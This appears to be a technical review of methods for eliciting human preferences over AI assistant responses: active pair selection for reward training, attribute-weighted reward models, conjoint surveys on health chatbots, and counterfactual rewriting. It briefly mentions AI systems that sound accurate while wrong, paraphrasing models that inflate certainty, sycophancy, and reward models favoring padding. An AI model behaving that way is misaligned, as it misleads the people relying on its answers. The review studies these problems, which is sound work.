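The third test used Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless (HH) dataset, which has 160,800 training pairs that people had already labelled. Han and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, another small model, on 80,400 or 96,480 of them. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained model's responses to 500 test prompts with the responses that people had preferred in the dataset. Models trained on planned sets had higher win rates at both set sizes and all three sampling temperatures.

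This result is less convincing than the one on film reviews. The baseline was the first 80,400 or 96,480 pairs in the file, which mixes helpfulness and harmlessness data. If similar conversations are grouped together in the file, the first half is less varied than a random half would be, which may explain part of the gain. Each prompt also had only one pair, so the experiment tested how to choose prompts to label, not how to choose among many responses. Han and colleagues plot the win rates but don't state them in the text, so it is hard to tell how many labels the design would save. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a small gain at any one temperature could be noise.

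### Other selection rules on preference data

Zhao and Jun compared their greedy rule (half the interval's width minus the size of the estimated difference) with random choice on human labels, also using the HH data. A frozen 2-billion-parameter model turned each response into a list of numbers, and only a final scoring layer learned from the labels, which they revealed in batches of 50. Averaged over 50 runs, the greedy rule predicted held-out preferences better than random choice and four other selection rules. D-optimal selection did well early but then improved little. Uncertainty sampling, which picks the pairs that look closest to a tie, started slowly but nearly caught up. Zhao and Jun leave open how a better reward model affects the final assistant.

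They then had each reward model pick the best of eight responses to 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models judged the picks. The greedy rule beat all five alternatives at three budgets, but some of the confidence intervals included zero. Its lead over D-optimal selection was smaller than its lead over the weakest rule.

In another simulation, Zhao and Jun tested their other algorithm, which recalculates the best allocation of labels in each round. They made 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, and the hard pairs all shared one direction in the feature space besides the one that determined the preference. Uncertainty sampling put most of its labels on the hard pairs, learned little about the other directions, and did much worse than every other method. So varying everything independently matters here, as it does in survey design.

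The largest savings come from an older experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues. On 2,000 questions with five answers each, their D-optimal design needed 150 rankings to order the answers as well as the best competing method did with 500. On 2,000 HH questions with two answers each, it needed 300 labels, while the best alternatives, including uniform random choice, needed 1,000. But Mukherjee and colleagues simulated the labels using a ranking version of the logit model, which they had fitted to the real feedback. The threefold saving therefore shows what the method can achieve when labelers follow the assumed model exactly. The experiment also didn't include training a language model on the results.

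### Where random choice does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain from selecting which response pairs to label instead of choosing them at random. The researchers trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters using online DPO, in which the current model writes new responses in every round. Reward models and models from the GPT-5 family supplied the labels. The selection rule first kept the prompts on which the model was least certain what to write, then took the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. Models trained on these pairs had win rates no better than those trained on random pairs, and sometimes worse, although each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

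This is weaker evidence against optimal design than it may seem. Pairs with a large difference in reward often have a predictable winner, so their labels tend to carry less information, and the rule doesn't make the chosen pairs vary in different ways. Zhao and Jun's rule does nearly the opposite and favors pairs whose winner is still in doubt. But Oh and colleagues suggest that a strong pretrained model needs little steering, and that its fresh responses may already vary enough for a random sample to cover what matters. That explanation would apply to better rules too. They didn't test larger models or other selection rules.

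Selecting pairs did help in one case where training was unstable. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness on random pairs, its average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by about 10 points with one judge and 12 with another, mainly because some runs collapsed. With selected pairs, its accuracy hardly changed. Oh and colleagues also saw models reach win rates above 90% according to a weak judge while losing more than 10 points of general accuracy. GPT-4.1 is a far better judge, but a win rate from a simulated judge is still not enough on its own to show that an assistant has improved.

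At the other extreme, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) matched the performance of ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. Its method uses estimates of the reward model's uncertainty to guide exploration, updates the reward model and the assistant as labels arrive, and adds a small positive nudge to each training signal. The tenfold reduction in labels comes from all of these changes together, so it is only a rough upper limit on what choosing better pairs might achieve. The paper's projected thousandfold reduction at a million labels is an extrapolation.

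These experiments support planned selection most strongly when labels are scarce and the plan spreads them over many features. When labels are plentiful and responses are varied, the gain over truly random pairs will probably be smaller, and there may be none.

### Internal features are not attributes

In the HH test by Han and colleagues, the features were 128 numbers that summarize the network's last hidden layer. One of these numbers may rise with length, formality and the use of lists together, and another may follow the topic. Comparisons that cover all 128 numbers well make the network's scores easier to estimate, but they don't ensure that labelers see short, deep answers next to long, shallow ones. The fitted weights also don't correspond to named attributes.

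A choice experiment instead spreads its pairs over named attributes. The same mathematics applies to both, so a gain from spreading pairs over internal features makes a gain from spreading them over named attributes more plausible. But a reward model may not represent such attributes well. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tested reward models on separate dimensions of preference and found that they often have difficulty capturing several at once.

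Training an assistant and measuring what people value can also call for different comparison pairs. Han and colleagues' criterion puts more emphasis on features that vary more among the assistant's responses. If half of the responses are long, a yes-or-no variable for length has a variance of 0.25. If 90% are long, the variance is 0.09, and an error in the weight on brevity counts only about a third as much. That is reasonable for training an assistant that will stay close to its starting model, but a researcher measuring the value of brevity most needs short responses when the model rarely writes them.

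A developer could combine the approaches by scoring a large pool of responses for length, depth and caution, then choosing pairs in which these scores vary independently. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that only 5% of the pairs set a short, deep answer against a long, shallow one. To have 200 such pairs among 400 labels, the developer needs a pool of about 4,000 pairs. Eight responses to a prompt form 28 pairs, so 143 prompts would be enough. Drawing the responses from several models, as *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) does to generate preference data, would probably add variety. This would be a choice experiment on natural responses, without specially written ones, but its quality would depend on how well the developer can score depth and caution automatically.

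### Asking people which features mattered

Labelers can also report directly what drove their choice. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, used pairs of mushrooms that varied in six features, such as color, smell and weight. They asked labelers which mushroom they preferred overall, which was better on each feature, and which features had mattered. Their reward model was a weighted sum of feature scores and learned equally from the overall and feature-level choices.

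The researchers used people's answers about which features mattered to create extra training data. If someone preferred a mushroom for its color and shape, the researchers assumed that the person would still prefer it if the two mushrooms swapped weights. With four unmentioned features, there are 15 ways to swap one or more, so one answer can produce up to 16 training pairs, including the original.

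In simulations, this method reached an accurate reward after fewer comparisons than ordinary choices did, and the advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered. It also beat ordinary choices on a flight-booking task that used real people's descriptions of what to look for, which GPT-4 converted into lists of relevant features. Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people to label mushrooms, 12 for each type of question, and got similar results. These participants chose using a tastiness formula they had been taught, rather than their own tastes. The study therefore shows that people can communicate weights they have been given, which is easier than working out their own.

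Each comparison also came with several extra questions, so fewer comparisons doesn't necessarily mean less work. People who answered all the extra questions didn't report significantly more frustration or take significantly longer than people who only made choices. People who answered the feature questions but didn't have to say which features mattered did report more frustration and took longer. The difference between these two groups may well be chance, since each had 12 people and it would be surprising if an additional question made the task easier.

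A bigger problem is that the swaps treat every unmentioned feature as irrelevant. Someone with the weights in the four-attribute example would give up 3.3 points of accuracy for a short answer. If this person mentions only accuracy, the extra pairs will push the estimated weight on brevity toward zero. A choice experiment avoids this by estimating the weight from choices alone. Peng and colleagues also point out that swapping is harder in text, since exchanging the toxicity of two answers is harder than exchanging the weights of two mushrooms.

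### Reward models with explicit weights

A reward model can also have named attributes and weights built in. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes one called ArmoRM. A language model with a new last layer predicts 19 scores for each response, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Wang and colleagues trained this layer on ratings from eight datasets. A second, smaller network takes the prompt and produces 19 nonnegative weights that add up to one. The reward is the weighted sum of the scores.

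The attribute weights depend on the prompt because fixed weights would be too rigid. Safety should count heavily when someone makes a dangerous request and hardly at all when someone wants help with algebra. The weights come from ordinary pairwise labels, so they reflect the correlations in those labels.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, while the conventional reward model it started from scored 83.6. The gains were largest on reasoning and difficult chat prompts, and the score on easy chat prompts fell slightly. ArmoRM also learned from the attribute ratings, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of explicit weights. It does show that a reward model can have readable weights without losing overall accuracy.

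Most of the 19 scores were highly correlated with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the other scores, choosing the multiple that brought the correlation to zero. This stops the reward from favoring padding, but it can also remove something people want. If the depth and verbosity scores have a correlation of 0.9, the correction removes about 81% of the variance in the depth score, including real differences in depth. The developers in effect decided how much length should count, though they could have used a choice experiment to measure how much it matters to people.

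Li (2025) used a decision tree in place of weights. People had rated the responses in the HelpSteer2 dataset on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and had also chosen between them. Li fitted a tree that predicts the choice from at most three successive questions about the differences in ratings. The tree for human choices split first on helpfulness, then correctness, then coherence. Li also fitted trees to the choices of language models. GPT-4o's tree was much like the human one, but the tree for the small Llama-3.1-8B split first on verbosity.

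Li concludes that people depend very little on verbosity when they choose. But helpfulness is itself an overall rating, so if padding makes an answer less helpful, the helpfulness rating will capture that effect and the tree will show no separate role for length. A tree with three levels also has at most eight end points, so it gives an order of importance but no tradeoff rate. The tree worked well as a reward model. With ratings predicted by a 27-billion-parameter model, it scored 95.4 on RewardBench, compared with 94.3 for the reward model on which Li built it.

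### How weights from a choice experiment could enter the reward

A developer could keep the attribute scores of a model like ArmoRM but take the weights from a choice experiment instead of learning them from ad hoc labels. ArmoRM's weights sum to 1, so the developer would divide the weights in the four-attribute example (1.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3) by their sum to get 0.48 for accuracy, 0.24 for depth, 0.16 for brevity and 0.12 for caution. For the weights to keep their meaning from the experiment, each score has to run from 0 at the attribute's lower level to 1 at its higher level.

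Suppose the assistant writes two deep, cautious answers to the same prompt. One is long with 94% of its claims correct, and the other is short with 91% correct. At 0.12 per point of accuracy above 85%, the long answer scores 1.08 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.98 and the short one scores 0.72 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 2.02. The short answer should rank slightly higher for people who would give up 3.3 points of accuracy for brevity, because it is only 3 points less accurate.

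This depends on accurate scores. If the scoring model overrates the accuracy of long answers by 2 points, the long answer gains 0.24 and wins. An error of 3.3 points cancels the whole preference for brevity, however carefully the researcher measured that preference. ArmoRM's scores were strongly correlated with verbosity, so such errors are a serious possibility, and training would amplify them.

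A choice experiment also doesn't determine how strongly to train, because the overall size of its weights depends on how consistently people chose. Doubling all the weights changes the best assistant in the same way as halving β, the strength of the penalty for distance from the starting model. So the developer has to set β separately, for example by testing a few values on new prompts.

The weights should differ between types of prompts, so the developer would need a choice experiment for each important type, or a single experiment with prompt type as a variable. It would be cheaper to keep the network that sets ArmoRM's weights, train it on ordinary labels, and add a penalty when its weights move far from those estimated in the experiment. The ordinary labels would then guide the weights for prompts that the experiment left out.

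The developer could add a conventional reward model's score to the weighted sum to cover humor, tact and other qualities that the four attributes miss. But if that model learned from labels in which deeper answers were usually longer, its score would bring back a preference about length, which the experiment was supposed to settle. The added score should therefore not change with length when the other named attributes stay the same. The developer could check this with pairs of responses that differ only in length.

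### No direct comparison so far

No published study seems to have compared a conjoint design with ad hoc pairwise labeling on assistant responses, using the same budget and kind of labelers. One of the closer studies is *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026), in which language models imitated individual customers and judged the same product profiles in three question formats. Choice-based conjoint came closest to a real purchase, but the answers were less consistent and gave some attributes too little weight. The experiment compared question formats without human respondents or assistant responses, so it doesn't show which pairs a developer should label.

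A fair test would give designed comparisons and ad hoc labels the same total budget, including the money spent producing or finding the responses that designed comparisons need. It would also include a random sample of pairs as a benchmark, since random selection has done well against more sophisticated rules. Testing only how well each method predicts people's choices between natural responses would favor ad hoc labels, which come from such pairs, so the test should also include pairs that break the usual correlations between attributes. It should also compare the widths of the uncertainty intervals for the tradeoff rates.

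## Surveys in which people choose between described assistants

Researchers have run choice experiments on AI assistants, mostly health chatbots, for several years. Participants read short descriptions of two assistants, such as "90% accurate, easy to understand, 5 yuan a month", and pick one. The attributes describe each service as a whole, and participants usually don't see any answers from either assistant.

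### A women's health chatbot

*Women's Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women's Health* (2025) reports a survey of 957 women at a hospital in Hebei, China, in enough detail for readers to check the arithmetic. The researchers chose six attributes after reading earlier studies, consulting experts in three rounds and testing the wording on 100 women. The table shows the levels and the estimated weights.

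| Attribute | Levels, with weights in brackets |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% (0), 70% (0.561), 80% (0.511), 90% (0.637), 100% (0.940) |
| Readability | harder to understand (0), difficult (0.207), easier (0.725), very easy (0.907) |
| Practical value | very impractical (0), less practical (0.180), more practical (0.584), very practical (1.085) |
| Content | gender knowledge (0), maternity (0.247), daily health care (0.664), diseases (0.751) |
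| Collects background information | yes (0), no (0.080) |
| Price | 0 to 20 yuan a month (−0.095 per yuan) |

These levels combine into 5 × 4 × 5 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 3,200 possible chatbots. The researchers picked 25 of them with an orthogonal design and used one as a fixed comparison. Each of the 24 choice sets offered this chatbot, one of the other 24, and the option of choosing neither. Each woman answered six of the choice sets and a repeated one. Excluding the repeats, this gave 5,742 choices, which the researchers analyzed with a conditional logit model, which assumes the same weights for everyone.

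Willingness to pay for a chatbot that is 100% accurate instead of 60% accurate is 0.940 / 0.095, or about 9.9 yuan ($1.40) a month. Most of that, 5.9 yuan, is for the improvement from 60% to 70%. Going from 70% to 90% adds only 0.8 yuan, and going from 90% to 100% adds 3.2.

The interval printed for 100% accuracy is probably a copying error. The abstract gives the same interval, 6.843 to 12.292 yuan, for very easy language, and its midpoint, 9.567, is exactly the estimate for language. Judging by the intervals for the other accuracy levels, the interval for 100% accuracy should be roughly 6.7 to 13.1 yuan. The interval for the weight on maternity content isn't centered on its estimate either. Neither error changes the conclusions.

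The opt-out could matter more, because analysts normally give "neither" a weight of its own and the published table has none. If the researchers left this weight out of the model, they treated "neither" as a free chatbot with the reference level of every attribute. If few women opted out, the model could fit their choices only by raising the weights of all the other levels. That would inflate willingness to pay, and might explain why the step from 60% to 70% accuracy seems to be worth so much more than the next two steps together.

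Taken literally, the weights also imply that women would pick a chatbot that is right 60% of the time but very easy to understand (a score of 0.907) about as often as an otherwise identical one that is always right but harder to understand (0.940). It is hard to believe that patients would accept wrong medical advice two times in five in return for easier language. More likely, many of the women read "60%" as a poor grade and didn't picture the errors.

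They also had little experience to draw on, since the fieldwork ran from December 20, 2022 to February 15, 2023, starting about three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The value people place on chatbots has changed quickly since then. *What is Generative AI Worth?* asked representative samples of US adults how much money they would want in return for giving up AI chatbots for a month. The average rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026, and the median rose from $3.40 to $11.40.

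### Importance scores depend on the range of levels

Researchers often summarize a choice experiment with an importance score for each attribute. They take the difference between the attribute's highest and lowest weights and divide it by the sum of these differences over all attributes. In the Hebei survey, practical value scored 28%, accuracy 24% and price 2.5%, and the researchers concluded that price was relatively unimportant.

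But they had used the weight for a single yuan, while prices in the survey ran from 0 to 20 yuan. Over that range, price changes utility by 20 × 0.095 = 1.9, more than any other attribute does.

| Attribute | Importance with price counted as 1 yuan | Importance with price counted as 20 yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 2.5% | 33.6% |
| Practical value | 28.1% | 19.2% |
| Accuracy | 24.4% | 16.6% |
| Readability | 23.5% | 16.0% |
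| Content | 19.5% | 13.3% |
| Background information | 2.1% | 1.4% |

*Young Adult Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Based Medication Counseling in China* (2025), a similar survey, supports the correction. It covered 340 people aged 18 to 44 in Shandong Province between October and December 2023. Prices again ran from 0 to 20 yuan, but this time the researchers calculated the importance of price from the whole range, which gave 30%. Calculated the same way, the figure for the earlier survey is 34%, rather than the published 2.5%.

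Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, reviewed 28 choice experiments on medical AI and repeated the error, listing effectiveness as the most important attribute in the Hebei survey. They recalculated importance only where a study had not reported it. Their own method, which multiplies a price weight by the range of prices, would have put price first.

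Even a correct importance score depends on the levels in the survey as much as on the people who answered it. In the four-attribute example, accuracy has a weight of 1.2 out of a total of 2.5, so its importance is 48%. If the researcher offers 90% and 95% accuracy instead of 85% and 95%, accuracy's weight halves to 0.6 and its importance falls to 32%, the same as depth's. This happens even though people's preferences are the same and brevity is still worth 3.3 percentage points of accuracy.

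Zhang and colleagues found that effectiveness was the most important attribute in 17 of 30 medical settings, and the format of the information was the least important in nine. They note that the range of values offered for each attribute may partly explain such results. For example, one survey offered diagnostic accuracy from 60% to 100% but waiting times of only 0, 15 or 30 minutes.

The medication survey shows how much this can mislead a developer. Its nearest equivalent to accuracy was the share of results that fit the person's symptoms, which ranged from 60% to 100% and had an importance of 37%. Detail, which was either "general" or "refined", had an importance of 5%. But participants would pay 3.84 yuan for refined advice and 6.73 yuan to raise the share of fitting results from 80% to 90%, so refined advice is worth as much as a rise of a little under 6 percentage points. If two candidate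 models differ by 2 points, that difference is worth about 1.3 yuan, and whether their advice is general or refined matters more.

This is one of the few published estimates of how people trade something like depth against something like accuracy. Tradeoff rates between two qualities are also easier to average than amounts of money. High-income participants would pay 45.32 yuan for highly accurate results and low-income participants 20.65 yuan, but a yuan matters less to someone with a high income. A developer who added up willingness to pay would give wealthier people more influence over what the assistant does.

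### Best-worst scaling and a mental health chatbot

A choice experiment can handle only a few attributes, so researchers have to decide which ones to leave out. Angermayr, Neuendorf and Scherr (2026), in *Patient-Centered Communication Preferences in AI-Powered Mental Health Chatbots*, did this with a separate survey using best-worst scaling, in which people pick the most and least important items from a short list. With four items, the two picks determine five of the six possible comparisons, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown.

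Angermayr and colleagues gave 414 US adults 18 such lists about seeking mental health advice. The 24 items came in three groups of eight, and each person saw every item three times. An item's score is the number of times people called it most important minus the number of times they called it least important, divided by the number of times it appeared. Response length appeared 1,242 times. People called it most important 127 times and least important 445 times, so its score was (127 − 445) / 1,242 = −0.26. Medical jargon scored −0.80, the lowest of all 24 items. In the same group, clear explanation scored 0.46 and the ability to assess symptoms scored 0.44.

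Best-worst scaling of this kind has no levels, so the low score for length doesn't show that people hardly care how long an answer is. The item was "length of response", with no mention of long or short, so someone who dislikes long answers had no way to show it. The score for jargon is even harder to interpret, since people may have called it unimportant because they don't want any. Each score is also relative to the other seven items in its group, so length might have scored higher if those items had mattered less to people.

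People may also be wrong about what drives their choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), 50 people who handle email at work saw pairs of situations and picked the one in which they would rather have AI draft the message. The situations varied in urgency, effort, the sender's importance and the type of email. Only effort significantly predicted the choices, and urgency had almost no relationship with them. Participants also ranked the four factors directly, but their rankings predicted their choices poorly.

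Angermayr and colleagues used the two highest-scoring items from each group in a choice experiment, which excluded length and jargon. They ran a pilot with 150 people to get initial estimates of the weights, then used these to create a Bayesian D-efficient design of 24 choice sets. In the main survey, 268 people each chose between two chatbots eight times and could not choose neither.

| Lower level (adds 0) | Higher level | Weight |
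|---|---|---|
| No reference to what the user said | Reflective listening | 1.26 |
| Basic screening | Evaluation of several symptoms | 1.25 |
| No support contacts | Direct contact with a health community | 1.09 |
| One-time interaction | Ongoing follow-up | 0.87 |
| Brief overview | Detailed explanation | 0.83 |
| Low scope of help | High scope of help | 0.62 |

Someone with these average weights would pick a chatbot that listens reflectively over an otherwise identical one 78% of the time, and a detailed explanation over a brief one 70% of the time. The order of the top three is uncertain because each weight has a standard error of 0.17 to 0.19. Angermayr and colleagues also calculate that people would trade 2.02 units of scope for one unit of listening. Because scope has only one step, this means that the step in listening is worth about twice as much as the step in scope.

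All six higher levels are improvements, and the survey attaches no price or waiting time to any of them. Participants read only the two words "detailed explanation", whereas reading one in a real conversation could take several minutes. The weight of 0.83 therefore shows that people like the idea of detail, but it doesn't account for reading time, which is the main reason someone might prefer a brief answer.

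The experiment also lost many participants. It was part of a larger one in which each person rated either a chatbot, an online community, an online clinician or an in-person clinician. Angermayr and colleagues dropped 387 of the 1,440 recruits (27%) because they could not correctly say afterwards which of the four they had rated. The attributes were the same in every group, so many people had apparently compared lists of features without thinking much about who would provide them. The chatbot group lost 51 of its 319 members (16%) in total, compared with about a third in the other three groups. Within the chatbot group, the checks removed older people more often, which makes the remaining sample less representative.

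### Transparency, clinicians and public providers

Other surveys cover features that a developer cannot change by training the assistant on better labels. Osaka University's *AI assistants offer challenging choice* (2024) describes an experiment in which 833 Japanese adults chose between assistants that differed in transparency, user satisfaction, monthly cost and energy use. Transparency had the largest effect, followed by performance and then sustainability. The university's headline is that consumers value transparency over performance, yet the lead researcher, Tomohiro Ioku, also calls transparency a secondary concern next to cost. "Performance" here meant user satisfaction, so the result doesn't show that people would accept more errors in return for an explanation. As usual in these surveys, the ranking also depends on the ranges tested, and wider gaps in satisfaction might have put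 performance first.

In *Large Language Model-Enabled Medical Consultation in China* (2026), Ma, Liu and colleagues surveyed 1,034 members of the public and 826 health professionals in October and November 2025. Each participant made nine choices in each of four settings: chronic disease, acute illness, cancer and sexually transmitted infections. Both groups disliked chatbots that work alone. When accuracy, waiting time, cost and privacy were equal, the public preferred a chatbot whose advice a clinician reviews to one that works alone, but liked seeing a doctor in person even more.

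For cancer, the weight on seeing a doctor in person was 0.358 among professionals and 0.172 among the public. Ma and colleagues read this as a stronger preference among professionals. The difference could also mean that professionals chose more consistently (a larger scale), so comparing how much longer each group would wait to see a doctor in person would be safer.

Participants could also reject both services. Professionals did so in 8.7% of choices about acute illness and 7.8% of those about cancer. The public did so in 4.3 to 4.8% of choices, depending on the setting. *Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Consultations* reports a survey that gave 713 adults in Hong Kong similar choices, with human, AI and hybrid consultations that differed in accuracy, waiting time, length, follow-up and cost.

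Lee and Yang (2025), in *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, registered a plan for a much larger US experiment, in which about 5,000 adults would each make ten choices between January and April 2026. Half would choose only among assistants from private companies, and the other half would also see one from a public institution. The assistants would vary in provider, performance, access conditions and monthly fee, and participants could always choose "None". Lee and Yang do not seem to have published any results yet. Their experiment should show whether people would switch to a public assistant, but it was not designed to measure what people want from an assistant's answers.

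### Stated and perceived accuracy

When a survey describes a chatbot as 90% accurate, participants can take that as a fact, whereas in real use they see an answer and have to guess whether it is right. This difference is partly an advantage of surveys, because a labeler who cannot check an answer may reward a confident mistake, and a developer who trains on such labels will get an assistant that sounds accurate but may not be. A survey can measure how much people would care about accuracy if they could see it, and the developer can then test how accurate the assistant is.

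The attributes in these surveys are hard to connect to a reward model's scores. "90% accurate" describes a chatbot's record over many answers, but a reward model scores one answer at a time. Participants also may not picture what a 10% error rate means, as the tradeoff between accuracy and readability in Hebei suggests. Most other attributes are abstract, such as "very practical" or "high scope", and could refer to many different things in a real answer.

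Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested how well people's abstract priorities match their reactions to real answers. They used the PRISM data, in which 1,396 people rated the importance of several attributes from 0 to 100 and then scored 29,347 responses from 21 models. On average, people rated the importance of safety at 80.5. But phrases that express caution had almost no association with the scores. When the other measured features were equal, a difference of one standard deviation in these phrases was associated with a difference of 0.05 points on a 100-point scale. Length, which the initial survey didn't ask about, had the strongest association, at 5.56 points per standard deviation.

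Chen and colleagues then checked whether people who gave an attribute higher priority also responded more to the text feature meant to represent it. On average they hardly did, with an extra effect of 0.09 points (95% interval −0.08 to 0.25). But they did give higher scores to models that other participants saw as strong on that attribute. So the priorities had some meaning, but they seem to concern an overall impression that simple text features capture badly. Counting cautious phrases, for instance, doesn't show whether the caution was appropriate.

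Concrete requests were more informative about length. People who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their other conversations. This suggests a survey should describe an answer as "about 100 words" instead of "concise". The evidence is indirect because the PRISM participants rated the importance of each attribute and did not choose between described assistants.

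### Hypothetical choices

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people choose in a survey and what they would choose if they had to live with the result. Respondents can agree to pay 10 yuan a month without actually paying, so the estimates of willingness to pay are probably too high. The bias would not change the tradeoff rate between two qualities if it inflated both weights by the same factor, but that seems unlikely for accuracy and brevity. Respondents can easily put accuracy first when they don't have to read a long answer, and they may also feel that they should.

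Zhang and colleagues cite research in which choice experiments correctly predicted more than 93% of real choices. This is encouraging, but accuracy can be high because the choices are easy to predict. If 90% of people accept a free vaccine, predicting that everyone will accept it is right 90% of the time. Predicting whether someone prefers a slightly shorter answer to a slightly more accurate one is much harder.

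Researchers can reduce the bias by carrying out some of the choices. In the experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people talked to a chatbot and then said whether they wanted the same one or a different one in a future conversation. They knew that one of these choices would take effect for a randomly selected 1% of participants. This gives everyone a reason to answer honestly, at little expense to the researchers. The participants had also just used the chatbot, so they didn't have to imagine it from a description. But a choice between "same" and "different" doesn't reveal a tradeoff rate, because it doesn't set one named quality against another.

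The same rule would work in a choice experiment. A developer could tell participants that some of them will spend a week using an assistant that matches a profile they picked. This is fairly easy for response length or caution, which a developer can change with instructions to the model. It is harder for accuracy, since few people would knowingly agree to spend a week with an assistant deliberately made less accurate.

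### Why brevity and caution are missing

None of these surveys measures preferences for brevity separately from other qualities, and none varies how cautious an answer is. The mental health survey comes closest on brevity by offering a choice between a brief overview and a detailed explanation, but these differ in depth as well as length. Caution is even rarer, since only one of the 163 attributes in the review by Zhang and colleagues falls under safety, and that one comes from a survey about heart monitoring.

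Caution is also hard to describe because more of it isn't always better. If a survey calls one assistant "cautious" and the other "reckless", the wording determines the choice. A researcher could instead use concrete levels, such as "adds a warning to every answer" and "warns only about serious risks". Even then, participants don't get ten unnecessary warnings in a row, which is when many people would start to mind.

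Reading that an assistant's answers are "about 300 words" takes a second, but reading one of those answers takes more than a minute. A survey can instead leave length out of the description and let people experience it. Brauner notes that his software can do this by having the language model mention some attributes in the text and reflect others in how it writes. His demonstration had 55 participants and used pictures of care robots, so it doesn't show how well this works for written answers.

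## Experiments that rewrite one property of a real response

Some researchers have participants read actual answers rather than descriptions of them. A participant sees two answers to the same question, ideally differing in only one property, and picks one. A language model produces these pairs by rewriting a response, but a model asked to change one property usually changes others too.

### Rewriting twice

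One way to test whether people prefer shorter answers is to have a model shorten an answer and show people both versions. The model may also fix typos, smooth the grammar or change the tone, and readers notice, so someone who picks the shortened answer may be choosing it for the polish. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people compared scientific texts by human authors with versions that a language model had improved. They tended to prefer the model's versions for clarity, which the prompts often mentioned, and slightly for authenticity, which the prompts did not mention.

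*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) solves much of this problem by rewriting twice. To study length, the researcher has a model shorten a long answer and then lengthen the short version. The researcher discards the original and compares the two rewrites. Both have the corrected typos and smoother grammar because the model wrote both.

Reber and colleagues developed the method to find out what reward models respond to. Write R for the reward, and Re(y, 1) and Re(y, 0) for rewrites of answer y with and without the property. For answers that start with the property, the estimated effect is the average of

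R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

If an answer starts without the property, the model adds it and then removes it. Lengthening short answers can have a different effect from shortening long ones, so Reber and colleagues can also estimate the two effects separately. In an experiment with people, participants' choices replace R.

They tested the method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its reward. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review had a reward of −7.6. The reward rose to −5.6 after GPT-4o rewrote the review to start with a consonant, and stayed there after GPT-4o rewrote it again to start with a vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an initial vowel lowers the reward by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites suggests it has no effect. Across the dataset, the error from a single rewrite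 grew as they added more typos, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

The unintended changes cancel only if they are the same whichever way the model rewrites and their effect on the reward doesn't depend on the property under study. Typo correction meets the first condition because GPT-4o fixes typos when rewriting in either direction. Changes in length often don't, because models tend to add facts when they lengthen an answer and remove them when they shorten it. The two rewrites then differ in content as well as length, and rewriting twice doesn't remove the difference in content.

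### How one property leaks into another

A rewrite meant to change only length can change other properties too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the instruction was to make the response longer and change nothing else. The short version has 10 words and states that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version has 41 words. It also recommends at least 30 minutes a day, names jogging and cycling, mentions cortisol, replaces "strengthens muscles" with "muscular fortification", and hedges with "may". These changes make it more detailed, more technical and more cautious.

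No model can make a response longer without changing anything else, because the extra words have to contain something. New facts add depth to the answer, while repetition may lead people to reject it for being repetitive rather than long. The researcher therefore has to decide what the added text contains, and the resulting weight on length applies only to that kind of addition.

Language models can change how cautious a text is when they rewrite it, even if nobody asks them to. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase or rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Depending on the model and the task, between 12.5% and 75% of the outputs expressed a different degree of certainty from the source, and most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Prompts that addressed the problem reduced it but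 didn't eliminate it.

This also matters for rewriting twice, because certainty can keep rising after the first rewrite, whereas a typo stays fixed. With one Claude model, 20% of medical sentences had become more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A response rewritten twice could therefore sound more confident than one rewritten once. For the scientific sentences, most of the change came with the first rewrite, so rewriting twice should work better for them.

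Human writers have the same difficulty. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) wrote three styles of chatbot apology for each of three kinds of error, without changing the correction that followed. The plain apology was just "I'm sorry", while the explanatory and empathic ones added a sentence, so the styles also differed in length. Among people who chose the plain apology, 61% gave its shortness as a reason.

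### Checking a factorial text experiment

A full choice experiment would vary several properties of the answer at once. With the four attributes of the earlier example, each question needs sixteen answers, one for every combination of accuracy, depth, brevity and caution. An answer with twenty claims could contain one false claim for the 95% accuracy level and three for the 85% level. The researcher would have a language model write each answer to its specified levels, then use a D-efficient design to choose which pairs to show people.

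Varying the instructions independently does not guarantee that the properties of the answers will vary independently. Suppose the instruction to write a long answer also moves depth halfway from shallow to deep, and the instruction to write a deep answer also moves length halfway from short to long. If brevity has a weight of 0.4 and depth 0.6, an answer written to be short gains 0.4 for brevity but loses 0.3 for depth, so brevity appears to be worth only 0.1. The researcher would conclude that people would give up 0.8 points of accuracy for a short answer, when the true figure is 3.3.

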